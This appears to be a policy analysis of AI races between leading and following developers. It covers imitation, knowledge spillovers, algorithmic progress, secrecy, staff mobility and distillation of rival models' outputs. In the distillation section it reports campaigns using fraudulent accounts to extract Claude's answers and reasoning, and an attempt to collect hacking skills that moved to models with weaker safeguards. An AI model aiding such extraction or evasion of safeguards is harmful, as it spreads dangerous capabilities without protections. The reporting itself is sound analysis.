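A developer who worries about the technology can still justify working on it by saying that others will build it regardless. The argument assumes that another developer would reach the same capability at about the same time and would be no more careful.

If one developer held back, another would very likely make the same advance. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of o1, and Anthropic and OpenAI are now so close that either could replace the other as leader. But these quick followers are weaker evidence than they seem. DeepSeek built R1 after OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, so we can't tell from R1 when DeepSeek would have built one if nobody had gone first.

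The assumption about timing is weaker. Epoch AI describes a "four-minute mile" effect, in which one company's breakthrough shows rivals what is possible and they work hard to repeat it. In Gan's model, too, a follower responds to the leader, slowing down once the leader has halted. A new entrant also adds to the pressure on other developers by competing for customers and staff.

Small effects of this kind add up. Suppose five companies are working towards a dangerous capability, and each can truthfully say that its own departure would delay it by only two months. If four left, and the effects simply add, the capability would arrive eight months later. The argument that leaving would make little difference is therefore most plausible for a minor follower in a crowded field and least plausible for a leader whose work the others copy.

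A developer may have good grounds for thinking that its rivals are more reckless. But several companies give this as a reason for building frontier AI, and they can't all be the most careful. Even a careful company can make matters worse on balance if its progress helps careless ones. To justify taking part, it would have to show that its influence on safety practice or the law outweighs the time lost because of its participation. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

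### An experiment on falling behind

Having a rival may also change how carefully a developer works. Formal models of races predict this, but direct evidence is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as two companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5, and Unsafe also earned more in that round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so races averaged nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

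Recklessness could cost the winner everything. A player who won or tied faced a risk of losing all earnings from the task:

risk of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Under these rules, a player can gain by abandoning caution while the other stays cautious. In a nine-round race at the 90% level, two players who always choose Safe each earn 9 points from the rounds and half the prize, for a total of 59. If one player chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize unless a setback occurs, which is a 10% risk, and expects about 99 points. The cautious player gets fewer than 9. But if both choose Unsafe in every round, each can expect only about 7 points.

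Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that players would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Players' scores on a separate test of risk appetite did not predict unsafe choices. Unsafe play looked more common in the 10% group, which was added later, but the difference was not statistically significant once they accounted for the course of the race.

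The clearest other pattern in the choices of the 338 participants was imitation. In a level race, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, each step by which a player trailed also raised that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third.

This second result, which gives the paper its title, is fragile. It just reaches statistical significance when the analysis includes each player's first-round choice (p = 0.048), but not otherwise (p = 0.113). It also varies with the player's previous choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimates instead suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns by exploring the data, so both need to be tested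 in a new experiment.

The experiment makes it more plausible that careful people will copy a rival's shortcuts, but it doesn't show how often companies do so. The participants, 44% of them from South Africa, made a few quick choices for small sums, whereas a company has a board, lawyers and a reputation to protect. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. The game may understate the problem in one respect, because an unsafe player could harm only themselves, while a company whose haste endangers other people bears only part of the harm.

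### The case against following

For many companies the better choice is to stay out. Even a leader can have thin margins. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in its third quarter, partly because it had to buy computing on expensive short-term contracts, although it made a profit before share-based pay and charges for a staff donation scheme. The followers have much less revenue to spread their costs over. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot at about $2 billion in August, lower than Rhodium's figures a month later. DeepSeek alone was seeking a second funding round of about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), which Liang reportedly hoped to spend within half a year. Huxiu warns that without matching income this expansion will be expensive and short-lived.

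Some companies have stopped chasing the frontier. Inflection AI, an American start-up that raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build a rival to ChatGPT, lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft the next year and turned to selling AI services to businesses. In China, 01.AI stopped training the largest models in early 2025 and began building products on other companies' models.

Others have chosen to compete on price. eWeek's *Why More Businesses Are Choosing Cheaper Chinese AI Models* suggests that Chinese developers may not need to close the performance gap if their models can handle large volumes of routine work at a fraction of the price. These companies still have to improve their models regularly, because routine work may come to require abilities that only the best models have today, but they can wait until others have found out what works.

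A company can also specialise without paying for a base model, as Anysphere did when it adapted Moonshot's model for programming. Each strong open-weight release makes this route more attractive, so followers that publish their weights give other companies a reason not to chase the frontier themselves.

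## How research knowledge spreads from leaders to followers

A follower that learns which of the leader's experiments succeeded can skip many of the rest. Economists call knowledge a spillover when one company pays for it and others obtain it without bearing its full cost.

Suppose there are ten plausible ways to build a new kind of model, but only one works and each costs $10 million to test. A developer that tries them in random order will run 5.5 tests on average and spend $55 million. A follower that knows which one the leader used needs only one test. A rumour that rules out five of the wrong ones cuts the average to three tests. A follower that knows only that the leader succeeded still has to search, but it no longer has to fear that all ten will fail, so it can justify spending more.

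### What imitation costs in other industries

*Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, by the economist Mansfield, describes the first study to measure the cost of imitation, which he and his co-workers published in 1981. The study covered 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. On average, imitators spent 65% as much as the innovator and took 70% as long. But for about half the products, they spent either less than 40% or more than 90% as much. For one product in seven, imitation was no cheaper than innovation, often because the innovator had know-how that no patent disclosed. Patents did little to stop imitation, since rivals had imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

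Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked companies in 130 lines of business how they learned about a rival's technology. Respondents rated each method from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Way of learning about a rival's new product | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Doing one's own research | 5.0 |
| Taking the product apart | 4.8 |
| Buying a licence | 4.6 |
| Hiring the rival's researchers | 4.1 |
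| Publications and technical meetings | 4.1 |
| Reading patents | 4.0 |
| Talking to the rival's employees | 3.6 |

A company's own research came first, which makes sense because a company that does none would struggle to understand what a rival had done. This limits who can follow. Respondents typically thought that three to five firms could duplicate a major new product. In China today, a recruiter quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) counts about a dozen companies that can sustain heavy spending on pretraining.

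In most of the industries that Levin and colleagues surveyed, duplicating a major unpatented product took one to three years. AI developers have often needed only months. One likely reason is that they don't have to build a factory for each new product. Mansfield's figures include the cost of plant, equipment and starting production, so his ratios are a poor guide to the cost of copying an AI model, but unwritten know-how probably matters in AI too.

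### How the knowledge travels

Leading companies now publish much less than they used to. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Followers have partly made up for this by publishing their own methods and models. DeepSeek published both the training method and the weights of R1, so a newcomer could study the method and start from the finished model.

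Employees still know what their companies no longer publish. Toner, who leads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that an algorithmic secret may be a single sentence, and that researchers often carry such secrets in their heads from one employer to another. Much of this movement is between followers. According to ChinaTechNews, nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team in a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. People also bring general skills that are not secret. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and interned at Google and Meta before returning to China (The Straits Times, *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars*, 2026).

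Researchers can also pass on what they know without changing jobs. Von Hippel observed in *The Sources of Innovation* (1988) that engineers often need unpublished know-how, and that the people most likely to have it work for competitors. Asking them can take much less work than figuring it out independently. Epoch AI lists gossip among AI researchers as one way ideas spread, and has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the o1 announcement.

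Theft is harder to measure, because victims may not notice it or may keep quiet. Toner gives three recent cases:

- In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology.
- In January 2026 an American court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips.
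- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

None of the three involved the weights of a frontier model, and Toner does not trace any of the material to a model that a follower later released.

Finally, a follower can learn a lot just from knowing that something works. Epoch AI's best example is AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing it, knowing its general architecture but not its exact design or how DeepMind had trained it. Their system, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and may have used about half the compute.

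Epoch AI's other example is o1, which several developers matched within months, some of them with several times less compute. Cloutier and colleagues note that by mid-2024 every major developer was already publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer, so some of this may have been parallel invention. OpenAI also probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real head start was longer than the gap between release dates.

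### Old capabilities get cheaper

Followers also benefit because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year, as researchers find better training methods and data. This trend is usually called algorithmic progress, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of it comes from data.

Estimates of the yearly fall in compute needed for a given performance vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) draws on an estimate that the pretraining compute needed halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it finds a similar fall, 3.2-fold, in the prices of running open-weight models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a sixfold fall each year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. Epoch AI's best guess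 is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Its estimate is higher partly because it tries to include the training that follows pretraining.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure. It uses only the models that reached each level with the least compute so far, which is close to what a follower cares about. But if a follower trains its model on a stronger model's answers, this method leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model. A three- to tenfold fall in required compute each year is a more sensible range for the effect of research knowledge.

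Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this progress. The access effect is that more developers can reach an existing capability. The performance effect is that a developer with the same budget can reach a higher capability. Suppose a capability takes 1,000 units of compute today, and the requirement falls threefold a year. A follower with 100 units can reach it in about two years and one month. By then, the leader's 1,000 units will do what would take 10,000 today. At a tenfold rate, the follower needs only one year, but the leader also advances faster. Algorithmic progress alone does not bring the follower level with the leader in either case.

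If a task has a ceiling, followers catch up once the leader can't improve any further. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy long ago. This matters for dangerous capabilities because a model may need only a certain level of skill to do harm, and the access effect will eventually bring that level within many developers' reach, even if the leader is far ahead.

The other qualification is that the same idea may be worth more to a leader than to a follower with fewer chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured progress comes from a few innovations that help more as training runs grow. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the compute. These experiments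 were tiny by current standards, so it is far from certain that the pattern holds for frontier models.

### What copying leaves undone

Epoch AI doubts that a follower with a tenth of a leader's compute could make up the difference by copying ideas. One reason is that leaders can copy followers too, especially those that publish their methods. Researchers also move both ways between leaders and followers.

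Followers also need time to train a model that uses a copied idea. If training takes three months, the leader stays three months ahead of even a follower that understood the idea on the day of release. Followers must also find out what works on their own systems. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they still have to do most of the research themselves despite spillovers. However, some of those experiments may be original research, so the figures don't show how much copying saves.

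Epoch AI's argument is convincing as a reason why followers don't overtake the leader. It is less relevant to whether they can stay a few months behind, for which they need much less than equality. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the leader and a follower both increase their training compute at the same rate, but the follower always has *k* times less. Suppose also that it gets each of the leader's methods after a delay of *d* years. Its lag in years is then

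lag = (ln *k* + *s* × *d*) / (*s* + *g*)

where *s* is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor for algorithmic progress and *g* is the same for growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts that growth at fivefold a year. With a tenfold gap in compute, the results are:

| Delay before the follower has the leader's methods | Lag if algorithmic progress is 3× a year | Lag if it is 10× a year |
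|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 13 months | 11 months |
| 12 months | 15 months | 14 months |

The lag in the first row is close to the six to ten months measured for open-weight models. This shows that a follower can have far less compute and still be less than a year behind. It doesn't prove that the leaders' secrets leak immediately, because real compute gaps vary and followers also train on the leaders' outputs.

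The table also suggests that a policy that kept every method from followers for an extra six months would add only about two and a half to three and a half months to their lag, because their training runs would keep growing in the meantime.

### Secrecy

Companies already have strong reasons to keep their methods secret, but secrecy has not delayed their competitors for long. OpenAI was secretive about o1, but DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that "nothing stays secret forever". The companies that Levin and colleagues surveyed also considered secrecy a weaker protection for new products than being first.

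A company that sells a model reveals that the model works, even if it hides how. It could avoid this only by keeping the model to itself, which would mean giving up the revenue and would leave the public and the government knowing less about the most capable systems. Toner argues that the information outsiders most need overlaps very little with trade secrets. Outsiders need test results, the goals a company trains its models to pursue, its reasons for thinking its precautions are sufficient, and data on how far AI is automating its own research. A law could therefore require companies to disclose this information while letting them keep training recipes confidential.

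Secrecy about methods also does harm, mostly to people outside the companies. Academics cannot check or build on work they can't read, and developers waste money repeating each other's failed experiments. For someone who wants the whole field to slow down, that waste is an advantage. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) classes continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse, since governments cannot make researchers forget a method. Barnett warns that this progress could eventually let small, unmonitored groups of chips train dangerous models. On that view, withholding a method that greatly reduces the compute needed is worth more than the few months by which it delays rival companies.

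### Security for weights and algorithms

Weights are easier to protect than ideas. A company can limit who has access to a frontier model's weights, and because they probably fill several terabytes, it can also watch for large transfers. These measures won't catch an employee who remembers an idea that fits in one sentence. But stolen weights would do the most damage, because the thief would get the model's full capability without the team, the months of research or the cost of training. A thief with enough chips to run the model would close almost all of the gap with it overnight.

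Better security would therefore mainly protect against a sudden jump by a follower. It would have little effect on the ordinary lag, which depends mostly on ideas and compute. Toner wants companies to be free to vet and monitor staff more intensively, which state employment law may discourage. But such checks slow hiring and can drive away people who dislike them. They seem justified for the few employees who can access the model weights, but harder to justify for everyone who attends a research meeting.

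### Limits on staff moves

A government could make researchers wait before joining a competitor. Even if a six-month wait stopped every idea from spreading for six months, it would add only about three months to the followers' lag, and in practice followers would learn many of the ideas sooner from papers, gossip and finished products. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. An American rule would also have no effect on moves between Chinese companies, such as from ByteDance to Tencent.

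Waiting periods for departing staff could make recruitment much harder. A researcher choosing between two employers has reason to avoid the one that would keep them idle for six months when they leave. Waiting periods would also make it harder for staff to resign over safety concerns, since they would have to stop working in their field for a time.

Barnett discusses a stricter measure, with governments tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. This is conceivable as part of an international agreement because the number of people who can advance the frontier is still fairly small. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to take part, and the measure would matter much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

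### Immigration rules

Immigration restrictions could easily help the followers they are meant to hold back. A visa ban might stop some foreign researchers from taking American methods home, but it would also keep out Chinese researchers, most of whom have tended to stay and work in the United States.

The movement of top AI researchers is already unfavourable to the United States. Carnegie China, a think tank, estimates that 40.6% of them worked in China in 2025, up from 27.1% three years earlier, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2% (The Information, *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*). *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of researchers going back to China. American policy may be adding to this, since the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers (The Straits Times, *In race with US, China struggles to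 recruit foreign AI researchers*, 2026).

China has had much less success attracting people who aren't Chinese, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants. But it may not need them. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports a Hoover Institution and Stanford study which found that China now produces frontier researchers who have never trained, worked or published abroad. American visa rules can't prevent these researchers from getting their training. Toner's proposal to screen the few people with access to the most sensitive secrets, whatever their nationality, would give up less talent than a broad ban and protect the information that matters most.

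## Training on a rival's outputs, and attempts to stop it

A follower can train its own model on the answers that a leading company sells to the public, without learning how the leader built its model. This technique is called distillation, and vetting staff does not prevent it. In 2026, American companies and officials accused eight Chinese developers of using it on an enormous scale, and members of Congress proposed a law against it.

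### From probabilities to collected answers

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) described a way to transfer what a large "teacher" model has learned to a small "student" that is cheaper to run. The student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible answer, including the wrong ones.

Suppose a teacher that recognises images looks at a photo of a dog and produces scores of 10 for "dog", 6 for "wolf" and 1 for "car". A standard formula turns each score *z* into a probability:

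probability of an answer = exp(*z*/*T*) / sum of exp(*z*/*T*) over all answers

The number *T*, or temperature, is normally 1. That gives 98.2% for dog, 1.8% for wolf and 0.01% for car, and the student would learn little beyond the right answer. At *T* = 4 the probabilities are 68%, 25% and 7%, so the student also learns that this dog looks much more like a wolf than a car. Training then tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

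loss = *w* × *T*² × (error against the teacher's softened probabilities) + (1 − *w*) × (error against the correct answer)

The weight *w* sets the balance between the two errors. A higher temperature weakens the training signal from the first term, so that term is multiplied by *T*² to keep the balance roughly constant. A small student usually can't match its teacher exactly, and the second term pushes its mistakes towards the correct answer.

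A rival normally can't use this method, because it would need the teacher's full probabilities and a commercial API typically returns only text. In the legal commentary *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) sees no evidence that anyone has obtained such probabilities from the leading American models. People now use "distillation" more loosely for any training on another model's outputs, though Epoch AI considers this inaccurate. To distill in this looser sense, the follower writes many prompts about an ability it wants, such as fixing buggy code. It collects the stronger model's answers, including any visible reasoning, and discards those that fail a check. Then it trains its own model to predict the remaining text token by token, as it would with examples written by people.

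The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts, and these grades serve as the reward for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude this way. Because the weaker model produces its own answers, and judging an answer is often easier than writing one, a model trained on these grades might eventually outperform its grader. A model that only copies can approach its teacher's ability but not exceed it, apart from small gains from discarding the teacher's mistakes or combining several teachers.

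Most distillation is uncontroversial. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and Toner notes that academics commonly distil commercial models for research. The leading American companies object when someone uses their models' outputs to build a competing model, which their terms of service forbid.

### Which abilities transfer

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI compares their percentage scores with R1's. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token, and R1's total parameter count is much higher than its active count.

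| Model | Active parameters (billion) | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32B | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14B | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7B | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student is within ten points of R1 on all three tests. The smallest still solves most of the easier problems in MATH, but its AIME score is nearly two thirds lower than R1's. It does only somewhat better than guessing on GPQA, where each question has four options. Factual recall also transfers badly to small models, and OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tests that rely heavily on it. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its breadth of abilities.

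The students learned to reason from R1, which had learned much of its own reasoning through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that a model trained to imitate human reasoning can't do better than the examples it imitates, and the same limit applies to a student that imitates another model. A follower that wants a model to reason well in many settings, such as operating a computer or working through a long programming task, will probably still need large-scale reinforcement learning of its own, which means building the practice environments and paying for the trial and error.

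Distillation makes later reinforcement learning more productive. The kind DeepSeek used needs the model to get some answers right, and a model that has first learned from a stronger one will answer more of the hard questions correctly at least some of the time.

### How much compute it saves

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar performance with several times less compute. The saving can look much larger on a single test. Models distilled from R1 needed several times less pretraining compute than conventionally trained models to reach their GPQA scores, but at least a hundred times less to reach their MATH scores. The difference between these results suggests that neither test is a good guide to general ability.

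Broader comparisons point to smaller savings. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the larger model's advantage is clearer on some other tests. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it.

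A rough calculation converts this into time. Suppose, as before, that training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by three to ten times a year. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor *f*, it shortens the follower's lag by

ln *f* / (*s* + *g*) years

where *s* and *g* are again the natural logarithms of the yearly factors for algorithmic progress and compute growth.

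| Saving from distillation | Reduction in the follower's lag |
|---|---|
| 2× | 2 to 3 months |
| 3× | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 6× | 5.5 to 8 months |

If the saving is threefold, ending distillation completely and permanently would therefore add about three to five months to the lag. This assumes that the saving applies equally to every ability, which the MATH and GPQA results make doubtful.

Followers don't need much data to benefit. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Even the larger figure is less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model.

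### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. It said it had identified each company with high confidence from technical traces, in some cases with support from other firms that had seen the same activity. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic detected it. When Anthropic released a new model during that time, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

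OpenAI and Google reported similar activity. According to the online law journal Just Security, OpenAI told the House's China committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation. On 23 April the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, signed by its director, Michael Kratsios (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). It warned of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities. Sokhansanj points out that Kratsios also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models.

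In a June letter, Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had carried out the largest such campaign it knew of (AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026)). Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic gave much higher counts in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and also accused Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

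| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, published in February | Exchanges with Claude, published in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

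Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept Claude's answers for training. Some requests contained confidential material. One request to analyse surveillance data came from a user who Anthropic believes is linked to the Chinese army, and who thought Moonshot's Kimi was doing the analysis.

The same month, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026), made the broadest accusation so far. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, accuses six companies, including StepFun, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies believe Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released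 Fable 5 in about June and Moonshot released K3 in July, so if the agencies are right, a follower can use a new model's answers to train and release its own model within two months.

Some of the advisory's details can't be right as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. At most, its outputs could have gone into later versions of V3.

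Alibaba had not responded to the state-run Global Times when the newspaper reported Anthropic's June accusation (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The report quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation is common across the industry. Tian is hardly neutral, since Anthropic later accused SenseTime too, but American companies also distil their rivals' models. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally do this to each other. Lichtenberg (2026) treats the dispute as part of a long-running debate over where to draw the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

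### How much of the catching up it explains

The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development work. They infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it improved their models. Anthropic makes the more moderate claim that the followers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, also treats the practice as a major issue in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

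Toner told the Senate in April that several other factors matter at least as much as distillation, including the skill of Chinese researchers and other forms of theft. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, mostly by supplying data, but it can't reproduce a whole model. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers follow so quickly, though public information doesn't settle the matter.

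Sokhansanj adds that DeepSeek is one of China's strongest developers, even though Anthropic's February count showed it had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax. This was a reasonable point in July, but later figures weaken it. In two weeks of September, Anthropic counted about 80 times as many DeepSeek exchanges as it had reported in February. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of benefit, since one long programming session with visible reasoning may be worth more than a thousand short answers.

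R1 is good evidence for Toner's view. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from the start, so DeepSeek could not simply collect it, and R1-Zero learned to solve most AIME problems through its own trial and error. The best evidence against it is the delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which one source attributed partly to better safeguards against distillation. Distillation probably accounts for a few months of the followers' progress, and for more of it in 2026 than when R1 came out.

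The accusers also have a commercial interest. Anthropic competes with every company it has named, and it cites distillation to defend export controls on chips, which it has long supported. It argues that people wrongly take the Chinese models' progress as evidence that the controls don't work. Nobody outside Anthropic can check its logs, but that seems a weak reason to dismiss its counts, because OpenAI, Google and the government have reported similar activity. Anthropic's interest matters more for its claims about how much distillation helped than for its reports that it happened. In September it wrote that distillation had given significant gains in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, but it gave no figures.

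Anthropic also argues that distillation spreads dangerous abilities without the safeguards that limit their use. According to its research, a student model can become more capable in biology or hacking even if the collected exchanges contain little about either, because better general reasoning helps with both. But a model can lack safeguards without being distilled. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of 1,120 questions without an external filter and 8.5% with one. Anyone who downloads the weights can run R1 without the filter, regardless of how DeepSeek trained it.

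Sokhansanj wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities and whether existing open-weight models already provide the same capabilities. If they do, restricting access to American models would do little to improve safety.

### Identity checks

Companies can look for patterns of use that suggest distillation and demand proof of identity from the accounts involved. Anthropic does this and bans accounts that fail to provide it. This makes collection slower and more expensive, but it would have to be extremely effective to stop a determined follower. If MiniMax did collect 100 billion tokens, blocking 96% of them would still have left it with 4 billion, which is enough to distil R1. Partial blocking still helps, because a follower that wants a wide range of abilities needs more data than that.

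Stricter checks also catch innocent customers. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and a detector flags 90% of distillers and 1% of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 ordinary customers. Asking all of them for identification would be a nuisance, but banning them would be a serious loss of business. Toner warns that some countermeasures could make American companies less competitive or divert resources from defending against other threats, such as break-ins.

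The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. With the same detector, more than nine in ten of the people who received worse answers would be ordinary customers, who wouldn't know their answers had been altered.

### Hiding the reasoning

The reasoning is often the most valuable part of a model's response. The answer to an AIME problem is a single number, which teaches a student almost nothing about how to solve the next one. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning partly for this reason, and Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning. According to Anthropic, several Chinese developers still extracted some of Claude's reasoning, and the company has since added further protections.

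Even if developers could hide their models' reasoning perfectly, followers could still train on final answers, programs and records of completed tasks. They could also develop reasoning through reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did. Hiding reasoning therefore makes catching up more expensive but doesn't prevent it. It also makes it harder for customers to see why a model gave a wrong answer.

### Withholding the strongest models

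A follower can't distil a model that it can't query. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it has not opened to the general public. Because copying alone can't make a model better than the one it copies, keeping the best model private also limits how good the copies can get. This gives a leading developer another reason to test for longer before release.

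But a company that gives up revenue by withholding its best model may achieve little if it acts alone. Anthropic says that Zhipu employees tried to collect hacking skills from Fable 5, gave up because the safeguards were too strong, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Because Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly level, followers lose little when only one of the two companies withholds its best model.

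### Law and sanctions

American law mostly doesn't treat distillation as theft, though politicians often call it that. Sokhansanj explains that copyright doesn't protect AI-written text without enough human authorship, and that distillation doesn't copy a patented method. Ordinary answers aren't trade secrets, because anyone with an account can get them, but Toner suggests that recreating a competitor's training data could still count as taking a trade secret by improper means. Breaking a company's terms of service is a breach of contract, but since a 2021 Supreme Court decision it usually isn't enough for a claim under the main anti-hacking law. Using false identities to get back in after a company has cut off access may be enough, so Sokhansanj recommends that the government pursue the fraud rather than the copying.

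The main proposed law is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representative Huizenga introduced on 15 April. It would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and it would authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0 after a session on 22 April, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank. It was not yet law in July, when Maldonado (2026) supported it in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* but asked for changes to protect legitimate research. IAPS also wants the White House to consider adding offenders to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies.

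Sanctions can't remove what a model has already learned. They might deter Alibaba, which has a large international business to lose, more than a small developer that gives its weights away. Sokhansanj expects them to work better as punishment than as prevention. They could also provoke retaliation. In September, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China had threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models.

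A broad ban could do more harm. If companies owned everything their models wrote, they could stop small developers and academics from learning from those outputs, even though the companies trained the models on other people's writing. Sokhansanj warns that this would concentrate AI in the few companies with the most compute and user data.

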